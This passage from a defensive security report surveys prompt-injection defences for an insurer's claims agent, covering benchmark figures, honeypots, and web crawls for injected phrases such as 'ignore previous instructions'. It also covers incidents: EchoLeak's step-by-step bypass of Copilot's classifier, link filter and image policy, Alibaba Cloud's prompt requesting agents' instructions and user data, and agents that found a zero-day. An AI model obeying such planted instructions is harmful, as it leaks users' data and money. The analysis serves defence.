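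Separating the models is not enough by itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an attacker may still manipulate the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. If the handler had asked the assistant to send a copy of the policy to the address in the email, the program would rightly contain a sending step, and a fraudster could supply the address. To guard against this, the policy document's label lists who may read it, and the rule would block a message to anyone else.

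*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo while the agent's task performance stayed comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise describes CaMeL as much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or a tool filter, and calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

Nasr and colleagues are less positive about CaMeL's usefulness. They left it out of their experiment because their attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios, where the agent makes its plan before it sees any of the attacker's text. But they think designs of this kind suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if the loss depends on the task. When the user's request settles every step in advance, as in the invoice example, CaMeL loses little usefulness. When the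 next step depends on what the agent reads, the plan has to cover every possibility or the agent has to stop and ask.

Much of the insurer's mail is of the second kind. A customer may report a broken window, mention a new address and ask about an old claim in the same email, so nobody can write the plan before reading the email. *AutoDojo* (2026) states that, in general, these designs need a clear specification of the agent's task, although they don't have to recognise an injection.

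*CARI* (2026) lists several systems that apply similar ideas. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to an agent's data, Progent lets the owner program the agent's tool privileges, and IsolateGPT keeps untrusted extensions apart from each other. Other systems build directly on CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends it to agents that operate a computer.

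Copying one part of CaMeL's design may not bring its benefits. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a reduced version that derived its rules from the trusted request and applied them to commands, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. This version produced no clear fall in attack success. An adaptation of Progent did no better and cut the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with measurements. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, so they don't refute CaMeL, but they suggest that an insurer may get little protection from adding a CaMeL-style rule to an agent it already has.

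The insurer would probably have to build the full version itself. In August 2026, SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported that no mainstream framework for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The article also describes a much simpler restriction, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself. The claims assistant does all three. It would satisfy the rule if it lost its payment tool and its ability to send anything, but the handlers would then have more work.

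### Developers' figures with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives unusually detailed figures on combined measures in commercial products. Probes check what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

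All the results below come from Anthropic's own tests. It tested coding and computer use with Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan, and browsing with attacks by professional red-teamers. Every model in the table reasoned at length before acting, an option the system card calls "thinking".

| Setting and model | Tries per scenario | Safeguard | Successful tries, without and with | Scenarios broken, without and with |
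|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 | Probes | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | Probes | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 200 | Probes | 0.45%, 0.41% | 8, 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 200 | Probes | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | Probes | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 10 | Auto mode | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81, 1 of 129 |
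| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | Auto mode | 3.70%, 0% | 11, 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 10 | Auto mode | 29.7%, 0% | 71, 0 of 129 |

The perfect browser score mentioned earlier therefore reflects Opus 5 and auto mode together. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

Probes stopped 70 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8 in coding, but only 28 per cent in computer use. The number of computer use scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight with probes. That increase is probably due to chance, but the probes gave no visible protection in this setting against an attacker with 200 attempts. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, showed a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt without safeguards.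 By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Safeguards can also differ widely in how much protection they give, so a customer who asks only whether a product has them cannot tell how well it is protected. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent with the old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Three other models showed the same pattern.

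It isn't clear in general whether a better model or a better safeguard helps more. In the coding test, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate more than adding probes to Opus 4.8 did. In the browser test, the older model with auto mode did far better than the newer one without it. The insurer has some control over both, because it can choose a different model and add its own checks to whichever one it rents.

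OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect prompt injections succeeded in 0.21 per cent of the company's own test queries, down from the 3.77 per cent reported earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is between models and does not measure what a safeguard around either one would add. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red and used GPT-Red for this evaluation, so an attacker with unfamiliar methods might succeed more often.

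A rough equivalent for Google is the test of its Model Armor safeguard, though the results come from Nasr and colleagues rather than a Google system card. Under adaptive attack with up to 800 tries, Model Armor lowered the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 100 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 75 to 56 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. The security vendor PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which any attack succeeds against Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is true, the model's clean results on other benchmarks depend as much on the attacks used as on the model itself.

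A test that finds no successful attacks should be treated with the same caution when safeguards are on. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found no successful attack, but that a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of tries. These results can both be correct, because the firm tested auto mode only on its 72 scenarios and the researcher looked for a different attack.

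### Which combinations add protection

Combining several similar filters adds little protection beyond what one provides. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still got past the model and every filter they tested, even when they combined several filters. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI differ somewhat in size and training data, but all three are small language models trained to tell harmless prompts from known attacks. An email that resembles none of the known attacks is likely to pass all of them, so the product rule would badly overstate what the second and third filters add.

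A filter that flags a document usually discards all of it, including the information the agent needed. In tests described by Help Net Security, PromptGuard blocked one attack on Qwen3-4B slightly more often than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks. If a fraudster hid an instruction in a customer's record, an insurer's filter might prevent the fraudulent payment but also leave the customer without an answer.

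Measures of different kinds can disappoint too. MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama-3.3 70B with extra training against injections, so the results from Nasr and colleagues show what training and a filter do separately and together:

| Llama-3.3 70B with | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
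| No added measure | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Extra training | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| PIGuard | 31% | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| Both | 38% | 0% | 64% | 93 |

The combination looks perfect against the fixed attack but does no better than the filter alone against the adaptive one, since the difference between 61 and 64 per cent is too small to be meaningful. The training stopped almost no attackers who kept trying, so it added almost nothing to the filter's protection, however different the two measures were.

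The last column is more encouraging, with the median number of tries rising from 14 to 93 in the scenarios that the attacker eventually broke. A program can make 93 tries very quickly if nobody is watching, but blocking the attacker after five failures would stop most of these attacks long before they succeeded. Training and filters may therefore be much more useful to an insurer that also detects and responds to attacks than to one that relies on them to prevent every attack.

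Auto mode's browser results are the best published evidence for combining unlike measures in a product. The probes check incoming content and the classifier checks the agent's next action, so the classifier can block an action even when the text that led to it seemed harmless. Anthropic says the two fail independently, but its figures don't establish this because they don't include separate rates for each layer on the same attacks. Both layers are also trained models, and the attack Heaton describes shows that a single approach can get past the whole arrangement.

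The case for fixed rules outside the model, such as the account check, is stronger because an email's wording can't affect them, although fewer measurements support it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of attacks by the company's red team on a range of agents. The team found that people routinely got around guardrails written into prompts and language models acting as judges. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can use the agent, running its code in an isolated environment, blocking outgoing network connections by default and keeping passwords and keys where the agent can't reach them. It gives no success rates, and one of the isolation products it recommends is its own. But its experience fits the results for CaMeL, which also relies on ordinary software for protection.

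The insurer would probably protect its claims assistant best by using a recent, well-trained model, one check on incoming text and a fixed rule on every payment, and by having someone watch for repeated failures. A second text filter would help much less. This ranking rests partly on reasoning about how the measures fail, because most of the experiments needed to settle it are missing.

### Comparisons that are still missing

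The most useful experiment would test each defence in a chain alone and then the whole chain, against an attacker who adapts to each setup. Anthropic's browser figures cover only the model with no added safeguards and the model with both the classifier and the probes. Without results for each safeguard alone, nobody outside the company can tell whether the classifier adds much to the probes, or whether one of them provides nearly all the protection.

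There is also no like-for-like comparison of different developers' models with safeguards switched on. In the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic cites, Claude ran without added safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have included some. The insurer can use those results to compare models roughly, but not to compare complete products.

There also seems to be no head-to-head test of CaMeL against a recent model with probes and an action classifier. Such a test would have to include tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, because CaMeL is likely to reduce the agent's usefulness most on those. It would also have to count the legitimate actions each system blocks. Anthropic's tables of attack success don't show that number for auto mode, so the insurer can't use them to work out how many honest claims would get stuck.

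The last measure in the insurer's chain is a handler who approves the agent's actions, but neither Anthropic's tests nor those of Nasr and colleagues included such a person. The insurer could fill some of these gaps for its own assistant by running the same attacks with each measure switched off in turn, mixing in ordinary claims to count false alarms, and then letting the testers adapt their emails to the complete chain, including the handler.

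## Observation of deployed systems: exposure and attacks in the field

Experiments don't show how often attackers target AI systems, so researchers also observe systems in use. They scan the internet for AI servers that accept requests from anyone, run decoy servers and record who attacks them, inspect the code of published add-ons, and search web pages for text aimed at AI agents that visit them. Each method detects only certain kinds of attack, so the results depend heavily on where researchers look.

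### Servers that answer strangers

A scanner sends a short request to a huge number of internet addresses and records which ones answer. Two recent scans looked for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no built-in login. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes 293 days of scanning with the internet-mapping company Censys, which found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. That total counts every server seen during the period, including the about 36 per cent that answered only once. Thirteen per cent of the servers accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at 23,000 servers, so the number open on any given day is probably far below 175,000.

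Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, from September to mid-December 2025. Nearly 230,000 servers had hosted Ollama at some point in that period, but only about 113,000 answered basic status queries as expected. They found the most servers in the United States and ranked China sixth, whereas China had the largest share in the SentinelLABS data, a little over 30 per cent, according to The Hacker News (2026). Girnus and colleagues had seen the number of Chinese servers drop suddenly in early 2025 and have no good explanation. The servers may have stayed open but become invisible to Shodan.

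This also makes growth hard to measure. Trend Micro's *State of AI Security Report 1H 2025* (2025) counted over 3,000 open Ollama servers in November 2024 and more than 10,000 about half a year later. The newest figure, 113,000, covers three and a half months of observations, which may account for some of the increase.

The scan identifies servers that a stranger could use, but doesn't show whether a stranger has used them. It also doesn't show whether a server belongs to a hospital, is a student's experiment, or is a researcher's decoy. About 48 per cent of the servers in the SentinelLABS data advertise that their models can call tools, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. A model can have this ability even if the server's owner hasn't connected it to anything valuable.

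On some servers, exposure alone is serious. Girnus and colleagues found 1,467 open MCP servers, which connect models to tools. Of the hosts they found, 70 offered a tool that runs database commands. If such a server has no login, anyone can read the database without exploiting a flaw. They also found 2,500 open servers running Chroma, a database that supplies documents to language models. A language model labelled some documents in a sample as personal data, but no human read them, and Girnus and colleagues warn against relying on the result.

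The insurer rents its model and has no Ollama server to expose. It can still use the method by sending requests to its own gateway from outside its network. If the gateway responds, it will also respond to an attacker. This kind of scan cannot test the mailbox, which has to accept messages from strangers.

### What attackers do to decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a real server and records what visitors do. Because it has no legitimate users, almost everything it receives comes from someone searching for servers. The security company GreyNoise ran Ollama honeypots that recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, including two campaigns.

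One campaign used server-side request forgery, an ordinary software flaw that lets attackers make a server connect to an address they choose. Ollama can download models from a registry, so the attackers gave it the address of a registry they controlled. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that this campaign reached 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. In the other campaign, the attackers sent about 80,000 requests to map AI servers. GreyNoise's analyst concluded that they were compiling lists of targets, since nobody would map servers on that scale without planning to use the results.

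Zenity Labs saw similar behaviour between February and June 2026. Its decoys imitated several AI products, including the gateway LiteLLM. They received tens of thousands of requests from hundreds of addresses that checked whether the server was running and which models it offered. The requests contained no exploit and used no flaw with a CVE number.

Such requests are weak evidence of an attack. Researchers who scan for exposed servers have to send similar ones, so SentinelLABS's project may have left traces in other people's honeypots. A large number of probes shows that many parties are looking for AI servers, but only some of them intend to break in.

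Security teams also use honeypots to measure the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first probe for it. This measurement doesn't apply to the requests Zenity Labs recorded, because they don't depend on a flaw. Attackers can list gateways months in advance and go straight to those addresses when somebody discloses a flaw in the software. An insurer that counts on having a few days to install an update would be safer if its gateway had never responded to requests from unknown senders.

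Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who set up Strix, an AI agent that looks for security holes, on a hijacked server and directed it against a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Another intruder accidentally sent a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a decoy, revealing a program for finding public LiteLLM gateways. Zenity compares this theft of AI computing power to the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The insurer's gateway would attract even intruders with no interest in insurance, because they could use the insurer's model account and run up a large bill.

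Honeypots mostly attract people who search the whole internet for easy targets. A fraudster who wants £400 from this particular insurer would write to its claims address and never contact a honeypot.

### Flaws in published connectors

Surveys of code find weaknesses before anyone attacks them. Girnus and colleagues analysed 19,000 public repositories of MCP servers and report that between 4 and 20 per cent, or 760 to 3,800 repositories, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. They don't give a false positive rate, so readers can't narrow the range. Common flaws include SQL injection and server-side request forgery, which are familiar from ordinary web software.

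They also blame AI coding assistants for many of these flaws, because 42.6 per cent of the classified vulnerabilities showed clear signs of AI-generated code. They estimate that at least 20 per cent of the repositories contained such code. These figures don't show that AI-written code is worse, because the 20 per cent is a minimum and counts repositories instead of lines of code. If AI tools wrote 42.6 per cent of all the code, one would expect that code to contain the same share of the flaws even if it were no worse than human-written code.

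A survey like this gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a connector that thousands of companies have installed. It also looks for mistakes, but a hostile connector may contain none and still send a copy of every email to its author. To count such cases, a surveyor has to judge whether a program does more than described. Model files raise a similar problem. Some formats run code when a program loads them, so a scanner has to separate hostile code from ordinary loading instructions. Before adding a connector to its assistant, the insurer should therefore check both the code and the connections the program makes when it runs.

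### Hidden instructions on the public web

Searching the web for indirect prompt injection can produce many false positives. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers reviewed the 27,860 matches, many of them in groups, and found that 12,075 were real injections. The other 57 per cent included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

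The real ones appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and were concentrated on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. Website operators had placed about four in five of them on their own sites, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and that visitors never see.

In April 2026, Google published a search of the same archive, using phrases to find candidate injections, its Gemini model to judge their intent and people to check the results. A month earlier, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published an analysis of injections in the company's own monitoring data. Google gives no percentages for the different kinds of injection, but the other two studies do. In the table, the figures for the study by Khodayari and colleagues also include 3,312 injections found through Censys and Shodan, and some injections count under more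 than one aim.

| Aim of the text | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an AI produce nonsense | 55.0% | 28.6% |
| Keep AI systems from using the content | 26.6% | 8.1% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 20.1% | not given |
| Promote a site, product or person | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Run destructive commands | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| Get past an automated content check | not given | 9.5% |
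| Trigger a payment | not given | 6.2% |
| Steal data | 0.1% | not given |

Of Unit 42's finds, 38 per cent were harmful, if destruction, payments, promotion of scam sites and attempts to get past content checks all count as harm. In the broader search, destructive commands and data theft together made up about 1 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the samples, since a security company's monitoring is likely to pick up more malicious sites than a general archive. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages are based on.

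Unit 42 and Google also reach different conclusions partly because they judge harm differently. Unit 42 rates an injection by what would happen if an AI obeyed it, so it counts a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as critical. Google found similar commands and attributed most of them to individual site owners who were experimenting or playing pranks, with little chance of success. Both descriptions can be true of the same page, because Google's describes the author's likely purpose rather than the possible damage. An insurer estimating how often criminals will attack needs to know that purpose.

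Unit 42 describes a page advertising military glasses that contained 24 attempts to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement, and another with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed advertisement checker. In a harmless case, one site owner told AI visitors to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

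Google saw malicious injections rise by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying count, readers cannot tell whether this means a dozen more pages or thousands. Many of the injections are also old. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the pages they studied from a year earlier, 66 per cent of those available already contained an injection.

They then tested 100 of these texts by having 13 models summarise the pages. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when the HTML code was included. Part of the drop occurred because the longer input exceeded what some models could process, so they produced no usable answer. But the code also contains clues that the text is invisible to human visitors, and converting the page to plain text removes them. The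 insurer's software should therefore delete invisible text before it converts an email, because afterwards the white text looks like any other sentence.

Deleting invisible text would stop only some injections. In the broader study, about 87 per cent of injections were invisible to human visitors, but in Unit 42's data the most common method was plainly visible text, at 37.8 per cent.

These searches miss injections with unfamiliar wording, most pages that require a login, and sites that show AI agents a different page than they show an archive's crawler.

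### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to its customers' agents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December 2026 that no such search would have found. A developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services. After about an hour, ordinary requests began to return errors, and some responses contained a long text addressed to the agent, with a request for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and permitted tools.

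The developer checked whether somebody had tampered with the connection and found that the responses came with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. A different program also received the responses, but only if it identified itself with exactly the same string as the official tool. With small changes to that string, it received ordinary errors instead. These tests come from one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

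Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. That explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered the countermeasure, although his account may already have been flagged for earlier heavy use. The developer's agent did not supply the requested information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

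The company said the prompt was defensive, but it contained a request for information that a data thief would want. Khodayari and colleagues could have classified it as both bot detection and data theft in their crawl, so even a careful reviewer can't always tell attack from defence by reading the prompt.

The most important detail for the insurer is that the text came through a genuine tool from a company the agent's user paid, rather than from a suspicious website. If the claims assistant treats only emails as untrusted, instructions in a response from the payment system or the gateway would get past that precaution. The insurer should treat the text in every tool response as outside data, even when the sender has a valid certificate, because the certificate proves only who sent the text.

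### How the field compares with the laboratory

The injections on public web pages are much cruder than those in the competitions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections they collected, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Most people who plant injections can't know which model will read the page or see whether the instruction worked, so they can't improve it the way a competitor can. In 800 summarisation trials, where commercial models had no tools to misuse, the models followed the injected text only 5 times.

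These findings are consistent with the laboratory results, which show what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they suggest that few such attackers leave their work on public pages. An attacker who has found a reliable way to deceive one company's assistant may prefer to send the attack directly to that company, which keeps it out of public archives. The damage would also depend on what the target can do, and the claims assistant can pay out money. By contrast, a security researcher at Forcepoint, which found ten malicious injections on live websites, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*) that an AI that can only summarise pages is a low risk.

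Against AI servers, the attackers in these observations mostly use missing logins and ordinary software flaws. There is much less evidence of successful attacks on the behaviour of models. But each method largely determines which of the two it can find:

| Method | What counts as a find | What it would miss at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Internet scan | A server that answers a stranger | An email with hidden instructions |
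| Honeypot | A request to a decoy | An attack aimed only at the insurer |
| Code survey | A known kind of programming mistake | A well-written connector that copies emails |
| Web crawl | A known phrase on a public page | A stolen gateway key |

Someone who finds an open Ollama server can give the model orders directly, so they have no reason to deceive it with a hidden instruction, and the honeypot records no prompt injection. A web crawl for suspicious phrases finds only prompt injection. Adding the two sets of results together would not give the true proportions of each type of attack. Measuring those would require complete records from the same working systems, covering network requests, the text each model read and the tools it used. The KEV catalogue can't provide the proportions either, since it lists only flaws with a CVE number.

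The insurer could collect some of the missing data itself by searching last year's emails for invisible text and known injection phrases. Somebody would need to read the matches, since more than half could be harmless. This would give a better estimate than the rate found on the web, which implies about one email with hidden instructions a year if 10,000 claims arrive by email each month. There is little reason to expect the same rate in claims, because a claimant can gain money from a successful injection and most website owners can't.

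## Incident reports: which measures failed and which were missing

Scans and decoy servers record attempted break-ins but rarely show what happened inside an organisation afterwards. With a good incident report, a reader can follow the attacker's route, see which measures failed, and work out which missing measures would have stopped the attack and who could have added them. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail for this. They involve an email assistant, a gateway like the insurer's and a tool for labelling medical images.

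### EchoLeak: safeguards passed one at a time

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs it from public sources.

The attack began when an employee asked Copilot a question and its search brought up the attacker's email together with internal documents. The model followed instructions in the email and put confidential details from the documents into an image's address, so the data reached the attacker without a click when the employee's screen loaded the image. Microsoft had three safeguards on this route:

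| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Detect injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links |
| Content security policy | Stop the screen from loading images from unapproved domains | A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses |

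These safeguards were very different from each other, but each had a permanent gap, and the researchers could look for the gaps separately. Once they had beaten the classifier and the link filter, the attack already worked on anyone who clicked the link, and they only had to remove the need for a click. If each gap takes a week to find, three safeguards delay such an attacker by three weeks. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates is therefore a poor way to estimate the chance of success for an attacker who gets feedback at every stage.

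Copilot also didn't firmly separate strangers' emails from the company's files. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have been impossible if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Only Microsoft could build in this restriction, and its patches reportedly added options of this kind. Customers couldn't repair the filters, but they could have reduced the possible damage by limiting which files Copilot could read.

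The paper's advice on other defences is less reliable. Reddy and Gujral include a table of which measures would stop which attack steps, and describe some entries as results of "our tests", although they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also write that strictly separating trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak, but predict in the table that tagging the text would not stop the automatic leak. The prediction in the table is more plausible, since models don't reliably respect such tags.

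Microsoft had already repaired a similar leak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), someone discovered in February 2024 that an email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and half a year later Aim Security had a version that needed no click. Amazon dealt with a comparable leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links as clickable. This is less convenient, but it doesn't require a filter to recognise every way of writing a link.

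Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers did not need to do anything, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against them. Problems in hosted services tend to go unrecorded, so this flaw is an exception. It also shows how much severity scores depend on the scorer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and the NVD gave it 7.5.

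A customer might have had trouble checking independently whether anyone had exploited such a flaw. In ShadowLeak, a related attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in 2025, the agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers. The victim's browser and the monitoring software on company computers could therefore miss the leak.

The insurer's claims assistant has to read emails from strangers, so the insurer can't exclude them. But the insurer controls the screen where handlers see draft replies. If that screen shows plain text and never loads remote images, this route is closed, whatever an email causes the model to write.

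### LiteLLM: malicious updates to a gateway

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the open-source gateway LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a domain LiteLLM did not own.

The attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token from the Trivy project and used it to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component. As LiteLLM's developers understand it, a compromised copy of Trivy then ran in their build system, the set of programs that tests and publishes new versions, and gave the attackers the credentials for publishing on PyPI.

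The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI and did not change its public source code, so an insurer that had paid for a review of that code would not have found the attack.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe three weaknesses in its build process in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were long-lived and readable from it, and the build did not require a specific version of the Trivy scanner. If the scanner had run in a separate environment without the credentials, it could not have leaked them. Short-lived credentials would have given the attackers much less time to use them. LiteLLM has since started to make both changes, which its users could not have made themselves.

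Pinning Trivy, or fixing the exact version to install, could also have helped. But the attackers had changed existing version labels, so a project that pinned a label could still have received malicious code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) therefore recommends pinning a fixed identifier of the code itself and using lock files, which contain checksums of the packages to install.

The insurer could have protected itself by pinning LiteLLM. The official Docker image, a ready-made installation of the gateway, pins its components, and customers who used it were unaffected. But PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Some companies may have installed LiteLLM only because another program needed it. Daniel Hnyk, cited in Willison (2026), found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

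PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that ignores packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been more than long enough to protect users from this attack. But it relies on other people finding the malware in the meantime, and if every user waited three days, those who now raise the alarm would do so later. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes unless they are exempt.

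The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Hnyk, cited by Willison | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

According to PyPI's own timeline, it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would have blocked the packages before anyone reported them. PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads also fits only the longer period, because over 40 minutes it would mean almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. But Hnyk used PyPI's public download data, so the disagreement isn't simply between PyPI and LiteLLM. His count and PyPI's imply roughly similar download rates, about 1,020 and 780 a minute, so most of the difference between the counts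 comes from the length of the period.

Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day. The insurer should check its own records over the most cautious period. LiteLLM advises users to check for installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload, and to replace every credential on an affected machine. Stolen keys can still work after the package is deleted. If the insurer kept the payment system's key on a different machine from the gateway, malware in the gateway could not copy it directly.

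### MONAI Label: an unknown flaw and missing basic protection

In September 2026, an attacker's AI agents found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source medical imaging tool. Anyone who could reach the tool's server could use the flaw to write files outside the intended folder. The attacker used it before a fix existed, which made it a zero-day. It later received the identifier CVE-2026-133968 and a severity score of 9.8.

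The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking that companies pay for to test their defences. According to *US tells agencies to patch a flaw hackers’ AI agents found* (Constantin, 2026), the operator gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and one goal, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a server. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours.

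Most of the AI agents' work that Amazon's security researchers describe failed. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on a Redis database. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) adds that the database accepted connections without a login, and that the agents used a flaw in a neighbouring program to map the internal network. They still did not gain control of the server.

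At another university, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on several services, roughly 80 a minute, again without success. A limit on failed logins could have stopped these attempts very early.

The agents were more successful against MONAI Label, where they took about 11 minutes to get from examining the program's functions to writing files on the server. That time excludes the long failures elsewhere and a later session in which the agents used the flaw to gain full administrator rights. The flaw was a missing check on file names, which a skilled person might also have found quickly. It is more worrying for defenders that the agents kept working for hours, at little cost to the operator, without anyone choosing the next step.

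In one session, a human operator intervened, gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and told them to attack other machines there. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026) notes that Amazon only inferred that this university had also been compromised, and that Amazon reported no theft of images or patient data. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker has links to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time settings and the choice of targets, but it did not connect the campaign to a known group or a government.

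An update could not have protected the first victim, because nobody had written one. Other measures were available:

| Measure | Who could have added it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check file names when users upload files | MONAI Label's developers | Removes this flaw |
| Require a login by default | MONAI Label's developers | Keeps out strangers unless the deployer turns it off |
| Turn on the optional login | The university | Keeps out strangers |
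| Keep the server off untrusted networks | The university | Prevents a direct attack from outside |
| Run the program with limited rights | The university | Limits the damage |

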